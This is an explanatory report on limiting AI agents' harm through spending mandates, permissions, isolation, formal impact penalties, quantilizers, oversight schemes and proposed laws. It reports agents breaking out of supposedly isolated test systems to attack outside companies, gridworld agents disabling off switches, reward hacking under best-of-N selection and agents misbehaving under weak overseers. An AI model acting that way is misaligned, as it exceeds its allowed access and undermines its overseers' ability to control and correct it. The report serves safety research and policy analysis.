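A shopping agent spends its user's money at other people's businesses, so the user needs banks and shops to enforce any spending limit. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that both card networks are developing ways for agents to make purchases, although many shoppers are wary of letting agents buy for them.

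AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. The user can approve each purchase or sign a "mandate" in advance that sets conditions for what the agent may buy. The user signs the mandate on a screen that no language model controls. Under the protocol, a payment mandate can include a budget and a list of the cards or accounts the agent may use. It applies only to that agent and should expire as soon as the task allows.

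When the agent finds something to buy, it sends the mandate with the purchase details. The shop must check that the items meet the user's conditions, and the company that provides the card details must check the payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, even if they use AI elsewhere. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it doesn't rely on the agent to report the limit honestly.

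AP2 is weaker at preventing an agent from using a mandate more than once. An agent that could use a $100 mandate at five shops could spend $500. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, so it becomes a hard limit only if the payment company also tracks which mandates have been used. AP2 also lets a single company play every role in a purchase, and then nobody independent checks the limit.

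A spending limit doesn't control what an agent buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still make unauthorized purchases. For example, an agent with $500 for office supplies could buy $400 of software that nobody wanted. Financial technology companies are therefore designing cards for particular kinds of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget.

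### Permissions and isolation

A permission gives an agent access to a particular tool, account, file or network. *Agent libOS* keeps permissions separate from budgets, because a budget limits how much permitted work an agent may do but doesn't authorize any of it. An agent with $100 left in its budget should still be unable to open payroll files it has no permission to read.

Permissions can prevent some harms that spending limits don't, such as leaks of confidential data. But two permissions that are safe separately may be dangerous together. One IBM developer described an agent that could use a confidential sales database and Google Search. The developer's team prevented the agent from using both together so that it couldn't put confidential data into a search.

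An ordinary permission is all or nothing, which makes it hard to decide whether to grant it. An agent may need to delete some files to finish its work, but with permission to do so it may delete all of them. Malhotra suggests deciding by whether people would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly turns a software test back on, the test fails visibly and someone can turn it off again. If it wrongly turns a test off, everything looks fine while a bug reaches customers. His team lets its agent turn tests on, but only people can turn them off.

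He also asks whether the agent could undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. For example, agents can turn new features on and off for Anthropic's own staff, but they don't have the separate access needed to release features to customers.

The strictest restriction is to isolate the agent on a system meant to have no outside connections. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had attacked another company's systems during a security test in July. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into real outside systems during tests that it had told them were simulations.

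Both companies know far more about AI than most businesses that use agents, yet they trusted limits that did not hold. An owner should therefore test whether an agent's system can reach anything outside it before relying on its isolation.

### What developers use and what it costs them

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and listed the controls the team had used. The table shows how many developers mentioned each control. The counts probably understate how many teams use each one, because a team may have used other controls for risks the developer didn't choose.

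| Control | Developers |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or formats | 15 |
| Checks on whether an action worked | 14 |
| Filters on data going in or out | 11 |
| Control over access to data and tools | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| Human approval or revision | 7 |
| Time limits on actions | 3 |

Many of these controls are not hard limits. Some teams put their agent's rules in its instructions, and one developer concluded that such constraints "are not really constraints". Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on AI models.

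Stricter limits can also make an agent less useful. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that limits require, which continues after release because teams have to update their controls as new risks appear.

Restricting an agent's tools can make it much less useful. Du and colleagues compared RATION with Tool Filter, a defense that limits which tools an agent can use. On the hardest set of tasks, 11.2% of attacks succeeded against Tool Filter, compared with 16.5% against RATION. But when there was no attack, agents using Tool Filter completed only 29% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81% for agents with no defense. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but its agents completed no tasks.

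RATION's agents completed 80% of ordinary tasks on the hardest set, almost as many as agents with no defense. This suggests that limits fitted to the task reduce usefulness much less than a short list of tools does. However, in the group of tasks where Du and colleagues compared token use, RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent.

Tighter time limits can reduce accuracy too. Ye and Tan gave an agent 50 logic puzzles under different contracts. It solved 70% of them with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning.

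Some of the IBM developers avoided the trade-off by giving their agents less to decide. One developer had replaced a fixed search process with an agent because the agent could adapt to more kinds of question, but found its behavior harder to reproduce. The team now runs it as a "predefined workflow", which is close to ordinary software.

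## Formal research on bounding the harm an agent can do

The budgets and permissions in the last section limit what an agent does, and companies hope they also limit the harm it causes. Researchers have tried to prove limits on the harm itself, mostly for simplified agents in mathematical models or small simulations.

### Why counting actions is not enough

The bound from the first section, n actions times a maximum harm h for each, helps only if every allowed action has a known maximum harm. An agent limited to one action can still cause the worst outcome if that action can delete a company's only customer database.

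Whether h is known depends on how narrow the actions are. A refund tool that rejects anything above $50 has a known maximum direct loss per use. A tool that runs any command the agent writes has no known maximum, so even limiting it to one use does not bound the harm.

The harm from several actions together isn't always the sum of their separate harms, either. Reading a payroll file harms nobody if the contents go no further, and emailing a stranger is usually harmless, but an agent that does both can leak everyone's salary. A company could instead try to assign a maximum harm to every sequence of actions, but an agent limited to ten actions, with 100 to choose from at each step, has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Blocking particular combinations, as the IBM team did with sales data and web searches, works only for the ones somebody has thought of.

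An agent can sometimes do harm just by reading. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies language-model agents in situations where looking at something permanently rules out a change the agent needs to make. It notes that recent tests of side effects focus on tool calls that change something and treat unnecessary reading as, at most, a wasted call.

An agent can also cause actions that its budget doesn't count. It can use two tool calls to write and run a program that deletes 10,000 files. If it can start ten helpers with ten actions each, they can take 100 actions between them, or start 100 more helpers. Software can make helpers draw on the original agent's budget, but an ordinary program makes no tool calls to count. To limit the program, the owner has to put the limit in whatever it acts on, such as the file system or the bank account.

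Another approach is to limit the agent's effects on the world, however many actions it takes.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make even a very powerful AI safe without listing everything it must not do. They give the AI a goal, such as filtering spam, and subtract a penalty for changing the world:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the goal, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. The value of u is capped so that the AI can't offset an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well.

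To measure R, they compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. They describe each world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, rather than the positions of atoms, because every action moves some atoms. In one version, R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

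For example, suppose the only fact considered is whether a county's electricity use is high, and the chance of that is 50% without the AI. Let u be at most 1 and μ be 10. A spam filter that raises the chance to 51% has an R of 0.01, so if it scores 0.9 on its task, U is 0.8. An AI that seizes the county's power stations to filter spam perfectly might raise the chance to 95%, which would make R 0.45 and U −3.5.

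This version of R can miss large changes when there are many facts. Suppose that without the AI, probability is spread evenly over a billion combinations of facts, and with the AI, over a different billion. The AI has changed everything, but each combination's probability has changed by only one in a billion, so R is tiny. Adding up the changes would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest change as only one possible measure. Naiff and Goel review the later proposals in *Low-impact agency* (2023) and still find a formal definition elusive.

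Choosing μ is also risky. An engineer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the engineer might lower it a million times without result and then skip the safe range with the next step. There may be no safe range, since people might notice and discuss anything the AI did, which would itself be an impact.

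They reply that designers can make exceptions for the effects they want. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI is designed to evaluate its actions as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Together, the two correct coordinates let the laser hit the asteroid and save the Earth, but the method fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

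The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. Its design has the AI calculate its own penalty, and the authors worry about what would happen if the AI modified the part of itself that does this. The cap is therefore inside the system, when it needs to be somewhere the system can't change it. The authors also acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch and not a general solution.

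### Relative reachability

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined impact by what an agent makes impossible. Their penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states of the world:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x in S, the set of all states. Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline for measuring the agent's effects, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The designers multiply d by a weight and subtract the result from the agent's reward.

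Suppose that a room has 100 possible arrangements and its only vase is intact in 50 of them. Breaking the vase makes those 50 unreachable, so d is 0.5. Moving a chair has no penalty in this version, because the robot can move it back. A robot crossing the room will walk around the vase if the detour reduces its reward by less than the penalty would. A robot making an omelette will still break eggs if the reward is high enough.

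An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this, but perhaps not by much. In a room with 100 vases that are each either intact or broken, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable. Breaking all 100 makes almost every state unreachable, so d rises only from 0.5 to nearly 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help but would require someone to decide which states matter.

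They tested the penalties in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves around a small grid. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal:

| Baseline | What it compares with | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break |
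| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It did neither of these things |

Relative reachability with the third baseline scored close to the maximum in all three main tests. But the researchers chose the penalty's weight separately for each test, using a score of the agent's true performance that the agent couldn't see. A designer who doesn't know in advance which side effects to look for wouldn't have such a score.

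The third baseline can also miss harm. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes nothing worse than the crash would, so it incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but say one is hard to define for every task. They also say their exact method is impractical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states.

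### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured what an agent could still achieve instead of which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals. It doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from the main task's reward.

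Suppose a factory robot has two extra goals, making widgets and keeping the floor clean. If it does nothing, it could later earn 10 for the first and 6 for the second. A shortcut that damages a machine would cut the 10 to 4. The penalty is that loss of 6 divided by the total of 16, or 0.375. Multiplied by the λ of 0.67 used in the experiments, it subtracts about 0.25 from the robot's reward. If the shortcut earns 1 and the safe route 0.9, the robot takes the safe route, because the penalty reduces the shortcut's reward to 0.75.

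The extra goals don't have to include the things people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test five were enough. Their explanation is that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals also tends to preserve what its designers want.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. If the formula penalized only losses, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty.

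In five gridworld tests, the full method avoided every side effect, including permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling the off switch. A version of relative reachability failed two of the tests, though Turner and colleagues expect it would pass them all with the same baseline and a penalty for gains. The successful agents had a perfect model of their world and looked nine steps ahead. A simpler version of the method that compared only the next step disabled the off switch. In the paper's worked example, disabling the switch now incurs a penalty of only 1 because the agent could still disable it one step later. With the discounting used in the experiments, comparing disabling the switch with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

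*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent had to add or remove certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward ignored. The penalty used a single extra goal, learned from random exploration. The table compares the agent with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

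| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells | 28% | About the same |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Add cells with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These reductions are large for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but the agent still disturbed many of them. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. The method also doesn't prevent damage while the agent is learning.

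SafeLife is still a game on a grid. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced AI agents because the measures require observing the state of the world. An agent that sends emails can't observe what everyone who reads them will do.

### Why a penalty is not a cap

All three methods let an agent trade harm for reward. In the factory example, if the shortcut earned 2 instead of 1, the robot would accept the 0.25 penalty and damage the machine. A designer could forbid any action whose penalty exceeds a fixed level. This would be closer to a hard limit, but it would only be as reliable as the agent's estimates of what its actions will do.

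Measuring harm against inaction also makes inaction look harmless. Suppose an agent controls a hospital's ventilators and stops sending commands. Its penalty under the stepwise baseline is zero, even if the ventilators need those commands to keep working. The usual answer is to have the main reward cover the agent's duties and the penalty cover everything else, or to make "keep the ventilators running" the default. Both work if designers know what the agent must not neglect, but designers introduced these penalties to avoid listing such things.

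### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose expected harm has a proven limit even if nobody can measure the harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the design.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution γ over actions, such as how often a person would take each action in the same situation. The agent ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be and keeps the best ones until their total probability under γ reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do.

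The proof is short. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks the others. If an action falls across the cutoff, only part of its probability counts. The quantilizer's probability p(a) of picking any action a is therefore at most

p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

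Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. This is true for any harm function c, so nobody needs to know what the harms are. No other method with the same guarantee chooses more useful actions on average, because the guarantee limits each action's probability to γ(a)/q, and the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as that allows.

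Suppose that a company's agent handles complaints, with its staff's past decisions as the trusted distribution. One decision in 10,000 exposes confidential data, which costs $50,000, and the rest do no harm. The staff's expected cost is then $5 per complaint. In the worst case, the agent's scoring is wrong in a way that ranks the harmful decision first:

| q | Chance of the harmful decision | Expected cost |
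|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 1 in 10,000 | $5 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $500 |
| 0.0001 | Certain | $50,000 |

An agent that always took the top-ranked action would expose the data every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 rarely does, but the limit applies to the average loss, so a single $50,000 loss remains possible. Over 1,000 complaints, the company should expect about one such loss, and it would still need an aggregate limit.

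One objection is that an agent that settles for good results might build a second agent that pursues the best possible result regardless of the consequences. MIRI replies that this action would be unlikely under the trusted distribution. If a person would do it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do it at most once in 100,000.

This reply, like the rest of the method, relies on the trusted distribution. If 1% of what the staff do is disastrous, the bound for q = 0.01 allows disaster every time. *when to use quantilization* offers a partial defense: people may forget to mention some failures when they specify a goal, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is plausible for tasks people already do well, but it helps less with new tasks, which have no record of safe behavior to copy.

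Counting only harm can also mislead. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose a group of surgeons does 110 units of good for every 100 units of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 choosing from their actions could do up to 1,000 units of harm, with no guarantee that it would do more good to make up for it.

### Many steps in a row

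The bound weakens quickly if the agent applies it separately at each step. Each step can raise an action's probability by a factor of 1/q, so T steps can raise the probability of a whole sequence by a factor of (1/q)ᵀ.

Suppose staff open a payroll file as their first step 10% of the time and, independently, email a stranger as their second step 10% of the time, so they do both 1% of the time. If an agent with q = 0.1 ranks these actions first at each step, it does both every time, which is 100 times as often. Over ten such steps the factor is ten billion, so a disaster that people would cause once in ten billion tries could become certain.

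This only happens when the harm comes from the combination of steps. If the steps are independent and their harms add up, the total expected harm over ten steps is still at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Someone who can show that no sequence does more harm than its steps would do separately can therefore use the simpler bound, but the plain action budget failed because it relied on this same assumption.

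The agent can also apply the method once, to whole plans. The factor then stays at 1/q however long the plan is, but the agent gains much less. With q = 0.1, it chooses among the best tenth of 100-step plans. To get the same guarantee by choosing at each step, it would need a q of about 0.977, which excludes only the worst 2.3% of actions.

### From theory to language models

A developer can easily build a rough version of a quantilizer from a language model by sampling N answers, scoring them and using the best, a method called best-of-N. This method can only pick an action that appears among the N samples, and the chance that a given action appears is at most N times its probability in a single sample. Expected harm is therefore at most N times the expected harm of a single sample. The bound is useful only if the model rarely generates harmful actions.

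Research on best-of-N supports Taylor's reason for limiting how hard an agent selects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that scores may be accurate only for typical answers, while a large N favors unusual ones. It proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers. Both studies concern answers from language models, not agents that act.

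*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions (N) grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random among several high-scoring actions helped modestly, but no single setting worked best for both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error.

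*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a guarantee closely similar to the quantilizer's. It starts from a policy, or way of choosing actions, that already meets a target for risk. It limits how much more likely an improved policy can make any action than the starting policy does, as a quantilizer limits p(a)/γ(a) to 1/q. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the risk stays controlled through repeated rounds of improvement.

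*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation and tests it on language-model agents. Other AI models oversee the agent by scoring each possible action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action for which usefulness minus λ times the penalty is highest.

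Nobody has to guess the right λ, because the software adjusts it after every action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the action caused, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the target average harm, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one violation, which holds the violation rate near one in ten.

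Overman and Bayati prove that average harm over n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a level at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But it can be loose at first. If λ̄ were 0.8 and λ₀ were 0, a target of 5% with η = 0.1 would guarantee only 14% after 100 actions.

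They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. These are the averages over ten runs of one game, with 100 actions in each:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

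The rates came close to the targets, and the agent lost no reward under the loosest target. The overseers were weaker models than the agent, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than any overseer they trust. However, the same model that ran the agent also counted the violations, so it may have missed some. In a second test on software tasks, weaker overseers also kept an agent's deliberate misbehavior near the target rate, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

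The proof assumes a fallback that does no harm and overseers whose scores for every other action differ from the fallback's. If they give a harmful action the same score as the fallback, the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ can rule it out. The software also needs feedback on what harm each action did. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates some errors and delays in this feedback.

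The method limits the rate of violations, not the total, so an agent that takes a million actions with a 10% target may commit 100,000 violations. Overman and Bayati also say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. The method becomes stricter only after a violation, which is too late if the first one deletes the only copy of a database.

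## Proposals to put caps on AI agents into law

Trading firms must limit the orders their programs send, but no law seems to set similar limits for AI agents in general. Proposals for such laws differ in what they would limit. Some would cap an internal property of the AI model, some would ban a list of dangerous abilities, and others would restrict what an agent can access.

### A ceiling on agency

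Two researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have made the most literal proposal for a cap. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest that regulators measure and limit an agent's "agency", which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide it into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences from one task to the next
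- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking a person
- goal persistence, or how long it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail

They chose these three because they appear most often in research on agency, in fields from biology to law. They don't claim the list is complete.

The measurement would use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which a language model turns text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates some property from those numbers. An earlier team used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on multi-step tasks, with one set for each part of agency.

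To adjust the agent, software would change the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activations at one point in the model, v is the direction linked to a property such as persistence, and α is how strongly the software pushes h along v. A second probe measures the result, and the software adjusts α until the measurement reaches a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An agent in critical infrastructure might have low settings for rigidity and independence but a high one for persistence, to keep it reliable.

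Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits in riskier fields, and forbid anyone to develop or deploy an agent above a maximum level. Boddy and Joseph compare this maximum to emission standards and limits on nuclear material, but don't suggest a number or explain how to combine the three readings into one level.

The paper also reports no experiments and acknowledges that the approach still needs testing on different kinds of agents and tasks. The chatbot research gives some reason to think it could work, but a model's guess about a user's age is probably much easier to read than its tendency to keep pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps.

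An inspector can weigh a drone without the manufacturer's help, but to measure a model's agency they would need access to its activations and an agreed set of probes. Two laboratories that trained their probes on different examples of persistence could get different readings for the same model. Boddy and Joseph would define the unit so that a push of α = 1 moves the reading by one standard deviation of the readings across a set of test tasks. They expect this to keep the scale stable from model to model. However, if one model's persistence varies much more between tasks than another's, the same unit could stand for different amounts.

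A probe reading can also look right when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. If software adjusts the activations until a probe reads 0.2, that reading shows only that the software changed the probe's output. An inspector would still have to test what the agent does.

The ceiling also does poorly on the conditions that make other caps work. Harm doesn't depend closely on persistence, the capped quantity, because an agent with almost none can delete a database with its first command. Anyone running a downloaded model can remove the code that adds αv. A few lines of ordinary software can also restart an agent every time it gives up, which makes the system persistent even though the model's measured persistence stays low.

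### Training compute

The thresholds in existing law that come closest to such caps are based on how much computation a developer used to train a model. The unit is the operation, a single calculation such as a multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second takes about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations.

| Law | Figure | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
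| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework (only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million) and report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same as California's |

All these figures are thresholds, so a developer may train a model with ten times as much computation and release it, as long as the developer carries out the duties. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, notes that the two state laws are starting to act as a national standard for catastrophic AI risks. Neither law limits what an agent built on the model may spend, delete or access.

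Training compute is easier to measure than agency, since a developer can calculate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it is only an indirect measure of harm. The same model, with the same training compute, can summarize memos for one company and control another company's bank account.

The compute thresholds also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today and better methods halve the requirement every year. In three years, a developer could reach the same level with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. Similarly, drones under 250 grams became capable enough that the UK extended its rules to lighter models.

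The EU's rule lets the Commission change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and apply the duties to a model below the figure if it judges the model capable enough. These powers make the rule more durable, but they also replace part of a simple numerical test with a regulator's judgment.

### A ban on listed abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, would go much further than these thresholds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on September 23, 2026, and Congress has not passed it. British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

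*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. People who broke the bans or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

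The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, the first of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

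This is a limit on capacity, but unlike a weight limit, it is not tied to a measured quantity. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so unless a regulator decides how much ability to deceive is too much, the limit could apply to nearly every language model in use.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, makes this criticism using the sponsors' own words. In a September press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, and both abilities are on the list. The article also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue about whether that counts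 as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

The wording matters more because the ban covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even inside a company, and because the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An AI developer might learn only in court whether its system is banned, whereas the maker of a 251-gram drone knows that it exceeds a 250-gram limit.

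Supporters could reply that the bill should cover today's systems, since the sponsors cite those systems' abilities as the reason to act. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a ban on every system that shows even one of the six traits. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might be able to fix a system instead of destroying it.

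In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. Such a bill would avoid the problems with words such as "deceive", but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it.

Some of the bill's critics share its sponsors' concern. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that Congress needs a more measured approach. Casar said that others, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

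### Limits on what an agent can access

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organizations adopt AI for a living, supports the debate that Sanders and Casar have started but wants Congress to regulate agents' authority too, meaning concrete powers such as holding passwords, running code, reaching a network, installing software and spending money. He made this argument in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

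Tsipursky would set stricter requirements for agents with more authority. A program that summarizes memos would need little oversight, while an agent that can change a company's live systems would need isolation, limited credentials, human approval for major actions, rate limits, detailed logs and a reliable way to shut it down. He also wants companies to report serious incidents to a regulator, with enough evidence for outside investigators to reconstruct what happened.

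His main argument is that authority is easier to observe than intelligence. An inspector could log in with an agent's credentials and see whether they give access to a protected database, whereas developers could argue for years about whether the agent has reached human level. This is an advantage over both the agency ceiling and the list of traits.

The Hugging Face attack also shows a weakness in the idea. OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents, so a list of the permissions it had granted would have made them look safe. A law would have to cover what an agent can actually reach, and someone would have to test that by trying to break out of the agent's isolation. Some permissions are also much broader than they look. For example, an agent that can run any code may be able to use the network, install software and spend money, unless something else prevents it.

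Tsipursky mostly proposes thresholds, under which more authority brings more duties but no amount of authority is forbidden. He also proposes rate limits and restricted credentials, which are caps, but he doesn't suggest figures for them.

### Official guidance on agents

Singapore has published the most specific official advice on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched in January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps. The first is to assess the risks and limit agents' powers, partly by giving each agent only the tools it needs.

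MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official announcement, describes these limits as recommendations, so a company that gives its agent every tool it owns breaks no rule in the framework. The framework remained guidance after the authority updated it in May. The update added case studies and new advice on systems with several agents and on agents supplied by other companies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

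In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, which the law firm Pillsbury expects to address privilege escalation, in which software gains more access than its owner intended. NIST has also published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling their access. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, NIST asks in it how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Companies still have no binding limit on tools, permissions or spending to follow.

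The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has no limits written for agents. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, it requires human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system. The Act doesn't cap the number of actions or amount of money, or specify which tools an agent may have. An agent that trades shares in Europe has binding limits on its orders, but they come from trading rules.

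### Liability and insurance

Courts could make developers and owners pay for the harm their agents do and let them decide what limits to set. Like physical caps, this approach has the advantage that nobody has to list every hazard in advance. It already works for small, clear losses, such as the discount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised.

People injured by AI agents could find it hard to win negligence suits in the US, because they usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the strange series of steps an agent took. An article from the Institute for Law & AI responds that this unpredictability results partly from developers' choices, because they often favor accuracy over making systems understandable. It proposes that courts use broad categories to decide whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care, but still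 examine the details of the case to decide whether the developer was careless and whether that caused the injury.

Liability has two limits that caps don't. Victims get money only after they are harmed, and only if someone can pay. A company with $1 million in assets has little more to lose from causing $1 billion of damage than from causing $1 million.

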